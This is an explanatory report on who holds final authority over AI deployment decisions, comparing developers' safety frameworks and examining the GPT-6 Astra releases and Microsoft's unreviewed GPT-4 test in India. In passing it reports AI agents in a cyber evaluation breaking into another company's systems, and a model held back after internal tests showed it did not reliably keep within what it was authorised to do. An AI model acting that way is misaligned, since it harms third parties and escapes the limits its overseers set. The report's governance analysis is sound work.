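# Who decides whether an AI model is deployed: developers' internal authority and their safety agreements with other organisations

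## Deployment decisions and the agreements that bear on them

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable general-purpose models and decide when people may start using them. They also make promises about those decisions to outside organisations, such as a business partner or a government institute that tests models for danger. These promises, called safety agreements, can be contracts, memoranda or public pledges. They may oblige the developer to hand over a model for testing, install safeguards or report its findings. The developer usually keeps final authority, meaning the power to go ahead when others have advised against it.

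Whether an agreement can stop a given model from being deployed depends on which stage of deployment it covers, who the other party is, and what that party can do if it objects. Announcements tend to be vague about these details.

### The stages of deployment

A developer makes a series of separate decisions about deploying a model over many months, and an outsider who has a say in one of them may have none in the next. An invented developer, Larkfield, and its new model, Tern, serve as an example.

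Tern finishes training in January. In February Larkfield's engineers begin to write code with it, and its researchers use it to help design the next model. This is internal use, which the literature mostly calls internal deployment, and it can last a good while before the public hears of the model. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The lead was shorter for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, which staff had "weeks before launch", as the company wrote in *GPT‑6 Astra*. Developers have begun to treat internal use as a decision with its own risks. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

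In April Larkfield gives early versions of Tern to a cloud company that will sell it and to a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Release starts at this point, because someone outside the developer now has the model, even though no customer does. More than 100 external red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) worked on GPT-4o over several months, according to OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They had snapshots from different points in training, with some safeguards closer to ready than others. This complicates any agreement about testing, since the version that worried the tester in April may differ from the one that ships in July.

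In June, a limited release goes to forty banks and hospitals. GPT-6 Astra also began with a limited release. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers would follow "in the coming days". An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a smaller group, which included the US government, received the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

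Tern's general release comes in July, when anyone with a subscription can use it. For Astra, the gap between limited and general release was about a week at most, so there was very little time for an objection from the limited phase to reach anyone who could act on it.

Adding features to a released model is also a deployment decision. In September Larkfield lets Tern operate a customer's browser and read their email. The model is the same one that the nonprofit tested in the spring, but it can now do damage that it could not do then, and a promise that covers only "new models" would not apply to the change. OpenAI's plan for Astra included a similar decision. A few testers would be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work at launch, and more defenders would get that access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

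The last decision is whether to withdraw the model. In November a researcher shows that Tern can be prompted to plan break-ins to company networks, and Larkfield has to choose between switching off a feature, cutting off some customers and taking the model down. Larkfield can do any of these because it runs Tern on its own servers. If it had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copies would remain in circulation whatever it decided.

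OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process more coarsely, into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Everything that happened to Tern from April onwards counts as external deployment under this scheme. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal use, found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. Anyone who reads or drafts a promise about "deployment" therefore has to establish which of these decisions it covers.

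### Four kinds of counterparty

Safety agreements differ most by who is on the other side.

A commercial partner is typically a cloud provider, an investor or a company that builds the model into its own products. It usually gets early access, and sometimes takes part in a joint review of risky releases.

An outside evaluator gets access to a model to test it, normally before general release and under terms governing what it may disclose. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is the evaluator that appears most often in this field. METR marks on its list of published work whether the company took part. Its evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are labelled "Partnership", while those of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are labelled "No company involvement". DeepSeek had published the weights of both models, so METR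 did not need permission to test them. An evaluator does need the developer's consent to test a closed model before its release.

Rival developers make commitments alongside one another, usually that each will meet a common minimum standard of testing and openness. The main example is the commitments that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes the commitments as voluntary. The British and South Korean governments announced them, but the companies were agreeing to a common standard for their own conduct.

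Developers usually promise governments early access for a state testing body, and occasionally a slower release. These arrangements, too, have depended largely on the developers' consent. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It would be the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

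### What the outsider may do

Knowing who the counterparty is reveals little about its power over deployment. A government may have only a right to be briefed, and a small nonprofit could in principle hold a veto if the developer had agreed to give it one. It helps to rank the possible rights by strength and identify the strongest one that a given agreement grants.

| Right | What the outsider may do about Tern | What Larkfield may do if it disagrees |
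|---|---|---|
| To be told | Receive notice of the planned date, or the results of Larkfield's own tests | Go ahead |
| To test | Run its own tests before that date | Go ahead, whatever the tests find |
| To advise | Put an objection to the people who decide | Hear the objection and go ahead |
| To publish | Make its findings public without Larkfield's consent | Go ahead, and answer for it in public |
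| To delay | Hold up the date for a fixed period | Go ahead when the period ends |
| To stop | Refuse, so that Tern may not go out | Change Tern until the outsider agrees, or break the agreement |
| To obtain a remedy | Seek a court order, money or an agreed penalty after a breach | Comply, pay or contest the claim |

With the first three rights, Larkfield can comply fully with its agreement and still deploy over an outright objection. It only has to send the notice, give the testers access and attend the meeting. These rights are still useful, because an outsider who can see nothing will rarely know when to object, and a developer may well change its mind when someone shows it a real problem. But a developer that has heard the argument and remains unpersuaded owes the outsider nothing further under these rights.

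The right to impose a delay is the first that binds a developer against its will, and delays matter in this industry. In November 2026, Anthropic put off the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial", saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Associated Press, published by WPXI as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic imposed that delay on itself, but an outsider who could impose one would have bargaining power, though only until the delay ended.

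A stop right has no such expiry, and a party that holds one can prevent or halt the deployment by objecting. If the developer deploys despite the objection, or skips a review that it had promised (as reportedly happened with a test of GPT-4 in India), that is an override, and what follows depends on the last right in the table, the remedy. Without a remedy, a stop right holds only for as long as the developer chooses to respect it. A remedy covers only what the developer promised. If Larkfield promised only to give notice, the outsider can complain about missing notice but still has no right to refuse the deployment.

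Publishing an evaluator's findings leaves the decision with the developer, but it can put pressure on the developer because customers, journalists, investors and legislators can all act on what they read. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) treats public scrutiny as a working form of accountability for released models, on the grounds that companies often make improvements once a problem becomes visible. They don't always do so, and the pressure depends on whether anyone reads the findings and cares, and on whether they appear before the release or some weeks after. It is also much weaker for internal use, where outsiders have no product to examine. If the evaluator needs the developer's approval to publish, the developer controls the pressure too.

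### Safety frameworks

Many promises about deployment appear in a different sort of document, the safety framework. This is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards they trigger and who approves deployment. Developers typically test whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks, and whether it could speed up AI research.

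METR put forward the idea in 2023. Anthropic worked with METR on the first such policy, the "Responsible Scaling Policy", and published it that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. The writer Holden Karnofsky later described the policies' common logic as "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model has capability X, then safeguard Y must be in place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts his argument that one attraction of this approach is that people can agree on the safeguard without agreeing on how soon the capability will arrive. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised each other and two governments that they would follow this practice, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework.

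METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared all twelve frameworks and found conditions for halting deployment in all but those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA. Eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had provisions for updating the policy.

The main difference between a framework and an agreement is who can change it. A framework is a unilateral policy, so the developer that wrote it can amend it. OpenAI called its own framework "a living document" in a progress report before the Paris summit (2025). In August 2026, while it was still working out how dangerous Astra might be, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework under which it was judging the model. The changes it described would make the rules stricter, but a developer that can tighten its policy alone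 can also loosen it. Changing an agreement requires at least notifying the other party, and may require its consent. Even so, an agreement can contain an exit clause that lets the developer lower or drop a commitment, for instance when a competitor has released a similar model without safeguards.

The Seoul commitments fall somewhere between an internal policy and an agreement with other organisations. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below certain thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds. The law firm Freshfields summarised them as the levels of risk that the company itself deems "intolerable".

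A developer's own framework can slow a model's development and release, as OpenAI's did with Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's scheme. Over the preceding weeks, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The same post concluded that the safeguards now "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and release began two days later. But OpenAI had written the threshold itself, and it decided both that Astra had crossed it and that the safeguards were sufficient. The procedure gave outsiders who disagreed with that last judgement no way to block the release.

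Companies' record on earlier pledges is some reason for caution about promises that nobody else can enforce. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept their voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft.

Legislation has started to change the standing of these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so whether a company follows its own framework is now a matter of state law. OpenAI has responded by keeping two frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses legal duties in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework remains the company's own policy and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone relying on a sentence from OpenAI should check which framework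 it comes from.

### The question to ask

In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the Trump administration's request. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). The executive order that preceded the request called on companies to submit their models voluntarily, although Altman's wording suggests the government could block access. OpenAIAgreed to the slower schedule, so it remains unknown what the government could have done if the company had refused.

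Most safety agreements have that gap somewhere, but it is hard to see while the parties are cooperating. A reader can find it by asking what would happen if they stopped cooperating and the developer wanted to deploy a model over the outsider's objection.

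## How to find who makes the final decision inside a developer

An outsider who wants to learn who could deploy a model over an objection should start with the developer's safety framework, since few other public documents contain a company's approval rules. They should use the current version and note who supplies evidence about the model, who makes a recommendation, who decides, who can reverse the decision, and who is only told about it. These details are easy to miss. OpenAI, for example, put most of them in an appendix on page 15, after long sections on biological weapons and cyberattacks.

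A framework may describe a decision without identifying who makes it. Suppose Larkfield's framework contains the sentence "Tern may be approved for release once the remaining risk is acceptable". The approver could be the chief executive, a committee or the manager whose bonus depends on the launch. The reader should record a gap rather than guess. Phrases such as "leadership" and "the appropriate governance body" are also gaps, unless the document defines them. A group that "reviews" or "advises" has no final authority, however senior its members are.

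Who makes the final decision can also depend on whether each rule applies to release, internal use or both, and on who can amend the framework. A chief executive who can rewrite the approval rules has more power than those rules alone give them.

### OpenAI's approval steps

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is explicit enough to follow step by step. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical", where it could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent, also needs them during development.

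OpenAI's own staff supply most of the evidence. Before a deployment, they run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that the results come close to what a determined attacker could get out of it. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report. For a model that needs safeguards, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, how well it works and how much risk remains. Outside evaluators may contribute if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available.

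Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group approves the threat models behind the tests and makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. But it only makes recommendations about deployment. It can recommend going ahead, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more restricted deployment.

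The decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates. Leadership makes the go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. It also appoints the advisory group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any decision the group has to make. The appendix adds that leadership may decide without the group's participation, since the group cannot "filibuster". The group's position is like that of an outside organisation with only a right to advise. Altman would be acting within the framework if he released a model over the group's objection or without consulting it.

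The board of directors can overturn his decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But OpenAI did not require leadership to tell the committee when rejecting the advisory group's advice, or to wait for the committee before a release. A reversal could therefore come after customers already have the model. Whether a board is in a position to use such powers depends on how the company is set up.

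Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

The same steps apply to some internal use. The framework covers powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, if they go substantially beyond earlier systems. A model that reaches High for cybersecurity also needs protection against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Leadership also decides on changes to the framework, after the advisory group makes a recommendation.

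### OpenAI's second framework

The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers OpenAI's legal duties. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The newer document sets a much lower threshold for harm, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also adds harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, to the risks under review. But it is less informative about who decides. A model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, and may be deployed, but OpenAI names no approver in that passage. The document refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for detail on deployment decisions, and does not itself state that the chief executive has final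 authority.

The document does identify the companies that answer to regulators. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the European code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for European purposes, but the document does not expressly give them the power to stop a release.

The two documents also differ in their rules for the highest cybersecurity tier. Both describe this tier, in nearly identical words, as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no such requirement and relies on the general rule that remaining risk must be acceptable.

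OpenAI does not appear to have replaced either document since the incidents of summer 2026. In August the company promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. The revision was already in progress then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but was still unfinished six weeks later. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It also said that a framework to codify this was in preparation.

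There is less evidence on the legal document. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to web pages, recorded an edit to the framework's page between 21 July and 11 August, but it only replaced a promoted article. The document's changelog is a better place to look, since OpenAI promised to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. OpenAI's lawyers run that process, and the board's safety committee and the Irish directors see material changes "for oversight".

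OpenAI wrote in its November blog post on the safety reviews between stages that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This is weaker than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews every deployment in scope. The wording may just be loose drafting, and a blog post does not amend a framework, but anyone relying on the group's involvement may want to check whether the next version of the framework still requires its review.

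### Six developers compared

The table below applies the same method to six developers. OpenAI's row comes from the Preparedness Framework. The other rows draw on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined the documents of twelve companies. Those rows describe the 2025 versions, so they need checking against the current ones. This matters most for Anthropic, which replaced version 2.2 of its policy in February 2026, after the researchers had finished their assessment. "Not identified" means that the study describes nobody in that role.

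| Developer | Supplies evidence | Recommends | Decides | Can reverse | Only informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal testers; outsiders if OpenAI chooses | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | Board | Employees on request; the public, for major deployments |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Authors of its capability and safeguards reports | Internal and outside reviewers, but no standing committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not identified | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust; staff and public, in summary |
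| Google DeepMind | Authors of its safety cases; outsiders optional | Not identified | A governance process with no specific body named | Not identified | Governments, in some cases |
| Microsoft | Internal evaluators | Not identified | Senior executives with delegated authority | Not identified | The public, on capabilities and limits |
| Meta | Internal threat modellers; outside experts "where relevant" | Company leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | Not identified | Not identified |
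| xAI | Staff roles not identified; outsiders possible | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified | The public, through evaluation results |

Five of the six rows have nobody in the "can reverse" column. Someone may still have this power, since a company's directors can generally overrule its managers whether or not a safety policy mentions it. But an outsider who objects after the decision cannot tell from these accounts whom to appeal to.

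Anthropic's row is the hardest to interpret. Under version 2.2, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions, which suggests the officer could refuse. The reports went to both the officer and the chief executive, and the two then shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Stelling and colleagues could not establish whether the officer helped run the business or checked on those who did. This matters a good deal to an objector, because an officer who helps run the business is defending their own decision.

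### How the frameworks scored on governance

The study behind these rows, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, also scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework received 0% for a criterion it did not mention, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment of the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

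The median score for governance as a whole was 20%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most of what the criteria call for already existed somewhere in the companies' documents. The six developers' scores are below, with the criteria that matter most for final authority.

| Developer | Governance overall | Rule for go/no-go decisions | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit |
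|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 75% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 75% | 10% or less | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 75% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 50% or more | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |

Most of these companies had written down how they decide, but far fewer had written down how anyone would check the decision. OpenAI's board, for example, can reverse a deployment, which earned the company a score of 90%, but its framework made no provision for internal auditors who might tell the board that staff had skipped a step. Anthropic promised an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed the right reports without assessing whether the model was safe to release.

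By contrast, the framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, gave the final decision to the board or the board's risk management committee. Naver scored 90% for board oversight but only 18% for governance overall.

The scores have limits, which their authors acknowledge. They rate what companies have written, so a firm with careful habits and a short document would score badly. A company's practice can also fall short of its document. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance with 38%. The 90% score for a board committee reflects its power on paper, whether or not the board has ever used it.

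### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made at least two decisions about GPT-6 Astra in 2026. In August it restricted work on the model inside the company, and in September it released the model with its cybersecurity features limited for most users.

Much of the August decision concerned training and testing. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it added monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. By 18 August some Astra training and evaluation met the company's new security requirements and continued, while "a significant number" of other workloads remained paused. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level and that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

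Whether a partial pause satisfied the framework is debatable. The text calls for a halt to further development "until we have specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that it had specified them by the time any given workload resumed. A critic could answer that the framework required a halt to the model's development, and OpenAI let some of that work continue. The framework gives nobody outside the company the power to decide whether OpenAI complied.

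In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and the detailed examples of safeguards in that version are for High. OpenAI had not made the update when Astra arrived. Instead, it explained what it required at the Critical level in the announcement of 1 September, two days before release began, which left outsiders almost no time to contest the standard.

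Outsiders mostly have to infer who made these decisions. Under the framework, Altman or someone he had designated should have made them, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's announcements use "we" throughout, as in "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision.

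It is not certain who was responsible for the evidence. The same article relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web observed that neither side disputed the arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams each handled one subject. There is a reasonable case for it, since the people assessing a model then work close to those building it. But the first column of the table then needs several names, and OpenAI has published only Jain's.

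The record does show who makes one decision, at a much lower level. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff on call can therefore stop a particular run without asking the chief executive, but this power does not extend to releasing a model.

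The restrictions at release fit the 2025 framework fairly well. One argument it accepts for a model's safety is "trust-based access", meaning that the people who get a dangerous capability are unlikely to misuse it. The advisory group can also recommend deploying a model on narrower terms. Limiting the cyber features to vetted users may have begun as such a recommendation, but it could equally have come from Altman, the product staff or the government.

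### GPT-6.1 Astra

Even less is public about the next model. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. In November OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back, and said that it sometimes holds models back because it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

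The evidence came from internal tests, and the decision was against release. The recommendation and the name of the person who decided are still missing. The standard has to be inferred, because the Preparedness Framework does not set a threshold for straying beyond authorised limits. Such behaviour does bear on the safeguards, since one way to argue that a powerful model is safe is to show that it consistently follows its instructions, and straying undermines that argument. This is a plausible reading of the decision, but OpenAI may have been applying newer requirements from its unfinished revision of the framework.

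OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the model as better protected against attempts to extract its private reasoning.

Holding back GPT-6.1 was costly, and it is evidence that OpenAI's internal process can stop a deployment. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the advisory group opposed a deployment and the chief executive wanted to proceed. Nothing public suggests that the two disagreed about either model.

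### A veto for the head of safety

One proposed remedy is to let the head of safety veto a deployment. At OpenAI, this would close the gap left by the "filibuster" sentence. A chief executive who wanted to release a model over the head of safety's objection would have to persuade that person, replace them or change the model. The veto would also make it clear whom to hold responsible. The Next Web asked whether anyone at OpenAI will have the standing to speak up the next time a model reaches a critical threshold, and a named official with a veto would have that standing.

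The serious objection to giving the head of safety a veto is that it changes who gets the job. If the head of safety can only advise, a chief executive loses little by appointing a sceptic, and may even want one. If that person can block a product worth billions of dollars, the chief executive has a strong reason to choose somebody who will rarely do so. Candidates will understand this too. The company could end up with a veto that nobody uses and blander advice than before.

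OpenAI's leadership appoints every member of the Safety Advisory Group and can decline to renew them after a year. The senior safety posts also change hands quickly. According to The Next Web, the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, and Dylan Scandinaro ran the Preparedness team for about five months before moving to other work. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose anyone for being compliant. But if someone in a post like these had a veto, they would keep it only as long as the chief executive was willing to keep them in the post.

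A head of safety's veto is weaker if the chief executive can replace them with someone more agreeable. The chief executive could not do this if the board appointed the head of safety for a fixed term and only the board could dismiss them. The company would also need a rule against releasing a model while the post is vacant, because otherwise a resignation just before a release would remove the veto. These protections depend on the board being willing to disagree with the chief executive, and some boards are not.

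Even an unprotected veto would have some value, because staff and reporters would notice if the company dismissed its head of safety during a dispute. Under OpenAI's current rules, by contrast, Altman could overrule the advisory group without anyone outside the company finding out.

The veto's scope matters as much as the veto holder's appointment. If the veto applied only to models above a threshold, whoever decided that a model fell below it could prevent the veto holder from reviewing that model. If it applied only to general release, the company could still give the model to forty banks or use it on its own code without the veto holder's approval.

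## The joint OpenAI–Microsoft safety board and the GPT-4 test in India

A head of safety's veto binds only people who work for the company, but OpenAI's models also reach the public through Microsoft, its investor and cloud provider. From 2021 the two companies jointly reviewed new models through a body called the Deployment Safety Board. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing search users in India without going to the board first.

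This is the best-documented case of a bypassed review in this field. Microsoft denied the test in 2024 and then admitted it. The New Yorker investigated it in April 2026, and a month later witnesses described the board under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk lost the lawsuit and said he would appeal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

### What the board was for

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had "together defined capability thresholds", and a model that crossed one triggered a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment presumably covers a partner putting the model into its own product. Staff at both companies gave the board files on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including the results of red teaming and, where the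 companies thought it appropriate, outside evaluations. The review was also meant to find out what the model could do, since its makers do not fully know this when training ends. Microsoft wrote that several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process.

Microsoft then separately reviewed the model as part of a product. For Bing, the joint board would consider GPT-4 itself, and Microsoft would then consider GPT-4 with Bing's content filters and limits on conversation length. OpenAI had a formal part only in the joint board's review.

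The description leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the board's power. Microsoft did not name the members, say how many came from each company, or explain what happened if the two sides disagreed. It is also not clear that the board could refuse. Microsoft's paper uses the word "review", and a company can go ahead with its plans whatever a review finds. People who have since talked about the board mostly speak of its approval, which suggests that staff expected to have that approval before they went ahead, though no published rule confirms this.

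The board's formal standing in late 2022 is also uncertain. Microsoft's paper dates the processes to 2021, but in 2024 the New York Times paraphrased a Microsoft spokesman as saying that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved GPT-4 technology for Bing in early 2023. The process may have existed before the board got its name, in which case Microsoft may have bypassed a working arrangement between colleagues rather than a body with a charter. Microsoft mentioned no contract clause behind the board and wrote that it expected the process "to evolve over time".

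### The test in India

Microsoft had access to an early version of GPT-4 in the months before the model's public release in March 2023. In November 2022, Microsoft was publicly testing a Bing chatbot called "Sidney" in India. Users had already noticed its problems, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, published in February 2023. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, credited the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with pointing out the evidence.

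Microsoft eventually described the test as a "small flight", its term for a trial with a limited group of users, that "mixed in" results from the early GPT-4 model. Any particular strange reply could therefore have come from another system.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI knew beforehand. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft proceeded without clearance, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The magazine's investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said to the New York Times that he had been told Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval, and that the board found out from a series of reports that Bing was behaving oddly towards users (Roose, 2024).

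If OpenAI advised against the test, someone there must have known about it in advance. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft raised the idea with OpenAI staff, who objected, and nobody took it to the joint board. But it is not publicly known who gave the advice, how firmly they put it, or whether anyone at Microsoft with authority over Bing received it.

Kokotajlo said that the safety board, once it knew, did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely. Microsoft said, in the Times's paraphrase, that the tests "received later approval". Both statements would be true if the board approved the tests after they had begun. Microsoft launched the new Bing worldwide in February 2023, and soon limited conversations to five turns because the chatbot behaved erratically in longer ones.

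OpenAI's directors, who sat on a different board with authority over the whole company, apparently learned of the test by accident. According to The New Yorker, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Windows Central also reported that Altman was present and did not share the information. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told The New Yorker that "it just was kind of completely ignored".

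The New Yorker passage refers to an early version of ChatGPT rather than GPT-4. Microsoft's admission is the better source on that detail, since Microsoft identified the model as one that "eventually became GPT-4".

### Denial and admission

The test became a public controversy in June 2024, when Kokotajlo and eight other current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, with approval.

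After the article came out, Microsoft reversed its position. Shaw said in a second statement that "after more research" the company had found that Bing did use the early model in a small test, which the safety board had not reviewed beforehand. Roose added this to the article, but the first version had already spread. The NZ Herald published a syndicated copy that includes only the denial. The newsletter Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the India test Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and reported that Microsoft denied it. Anyone who read only those accounts would have thought the allegation was disputed, although it was the best-supported one in the article.

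Microsoft's reversal is the strongest evidence in the case because it went against the company's interests. Microsoft confirmed only that there had been no prior review, not that the rules had required one. The New Yorker described the review as required, but Microsoft could still argue that a small trial of an unfinished model was not a "deployment", or that the model had not crossed a threshold.

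OpenAI has been less specific. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told the Times that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems", but her statement did not mention India.

The 2026 trial added some sworn testimony about the India test. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee whom Musk's lawyers called, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Her testimony matches what Microsoft had conceded two years earlier. The jury also saw parts of McCauley's recorded deposition. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she spoke of the directors' "real doubts" about what Altman told them and of his resistance to oversight. The site's report on her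 testimony does not include the New Yorker's story of the employee who asked her about the breach.

### The features that Altman said were approved

The directors had a second reason to doubt what they heard about the joint board. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that the joint board had approved only one.

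Toner was also among the witnesses the jury heard (Fortune, 2026), but this version of the dispute comes from journalism and carries less weight than a sworn statement. It doesn't establish why Altman got the number wrong, if he did. He may have misled the directors on purpose, or someone may have summarised a meeting poorly for him. People could also disagree about whether an approval with conditions counted as an approval.

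Whatever the reason, the episode shows a weakness in OpenAI's oversight of the joint board. The directors could overrule Altman on a release, but they relied on him to tell them what the joint board had decided. Toner found the discrepancy only because she looked into it. If the joint board had sent its decision directly to the directors in writing, they would have known at once what it was.

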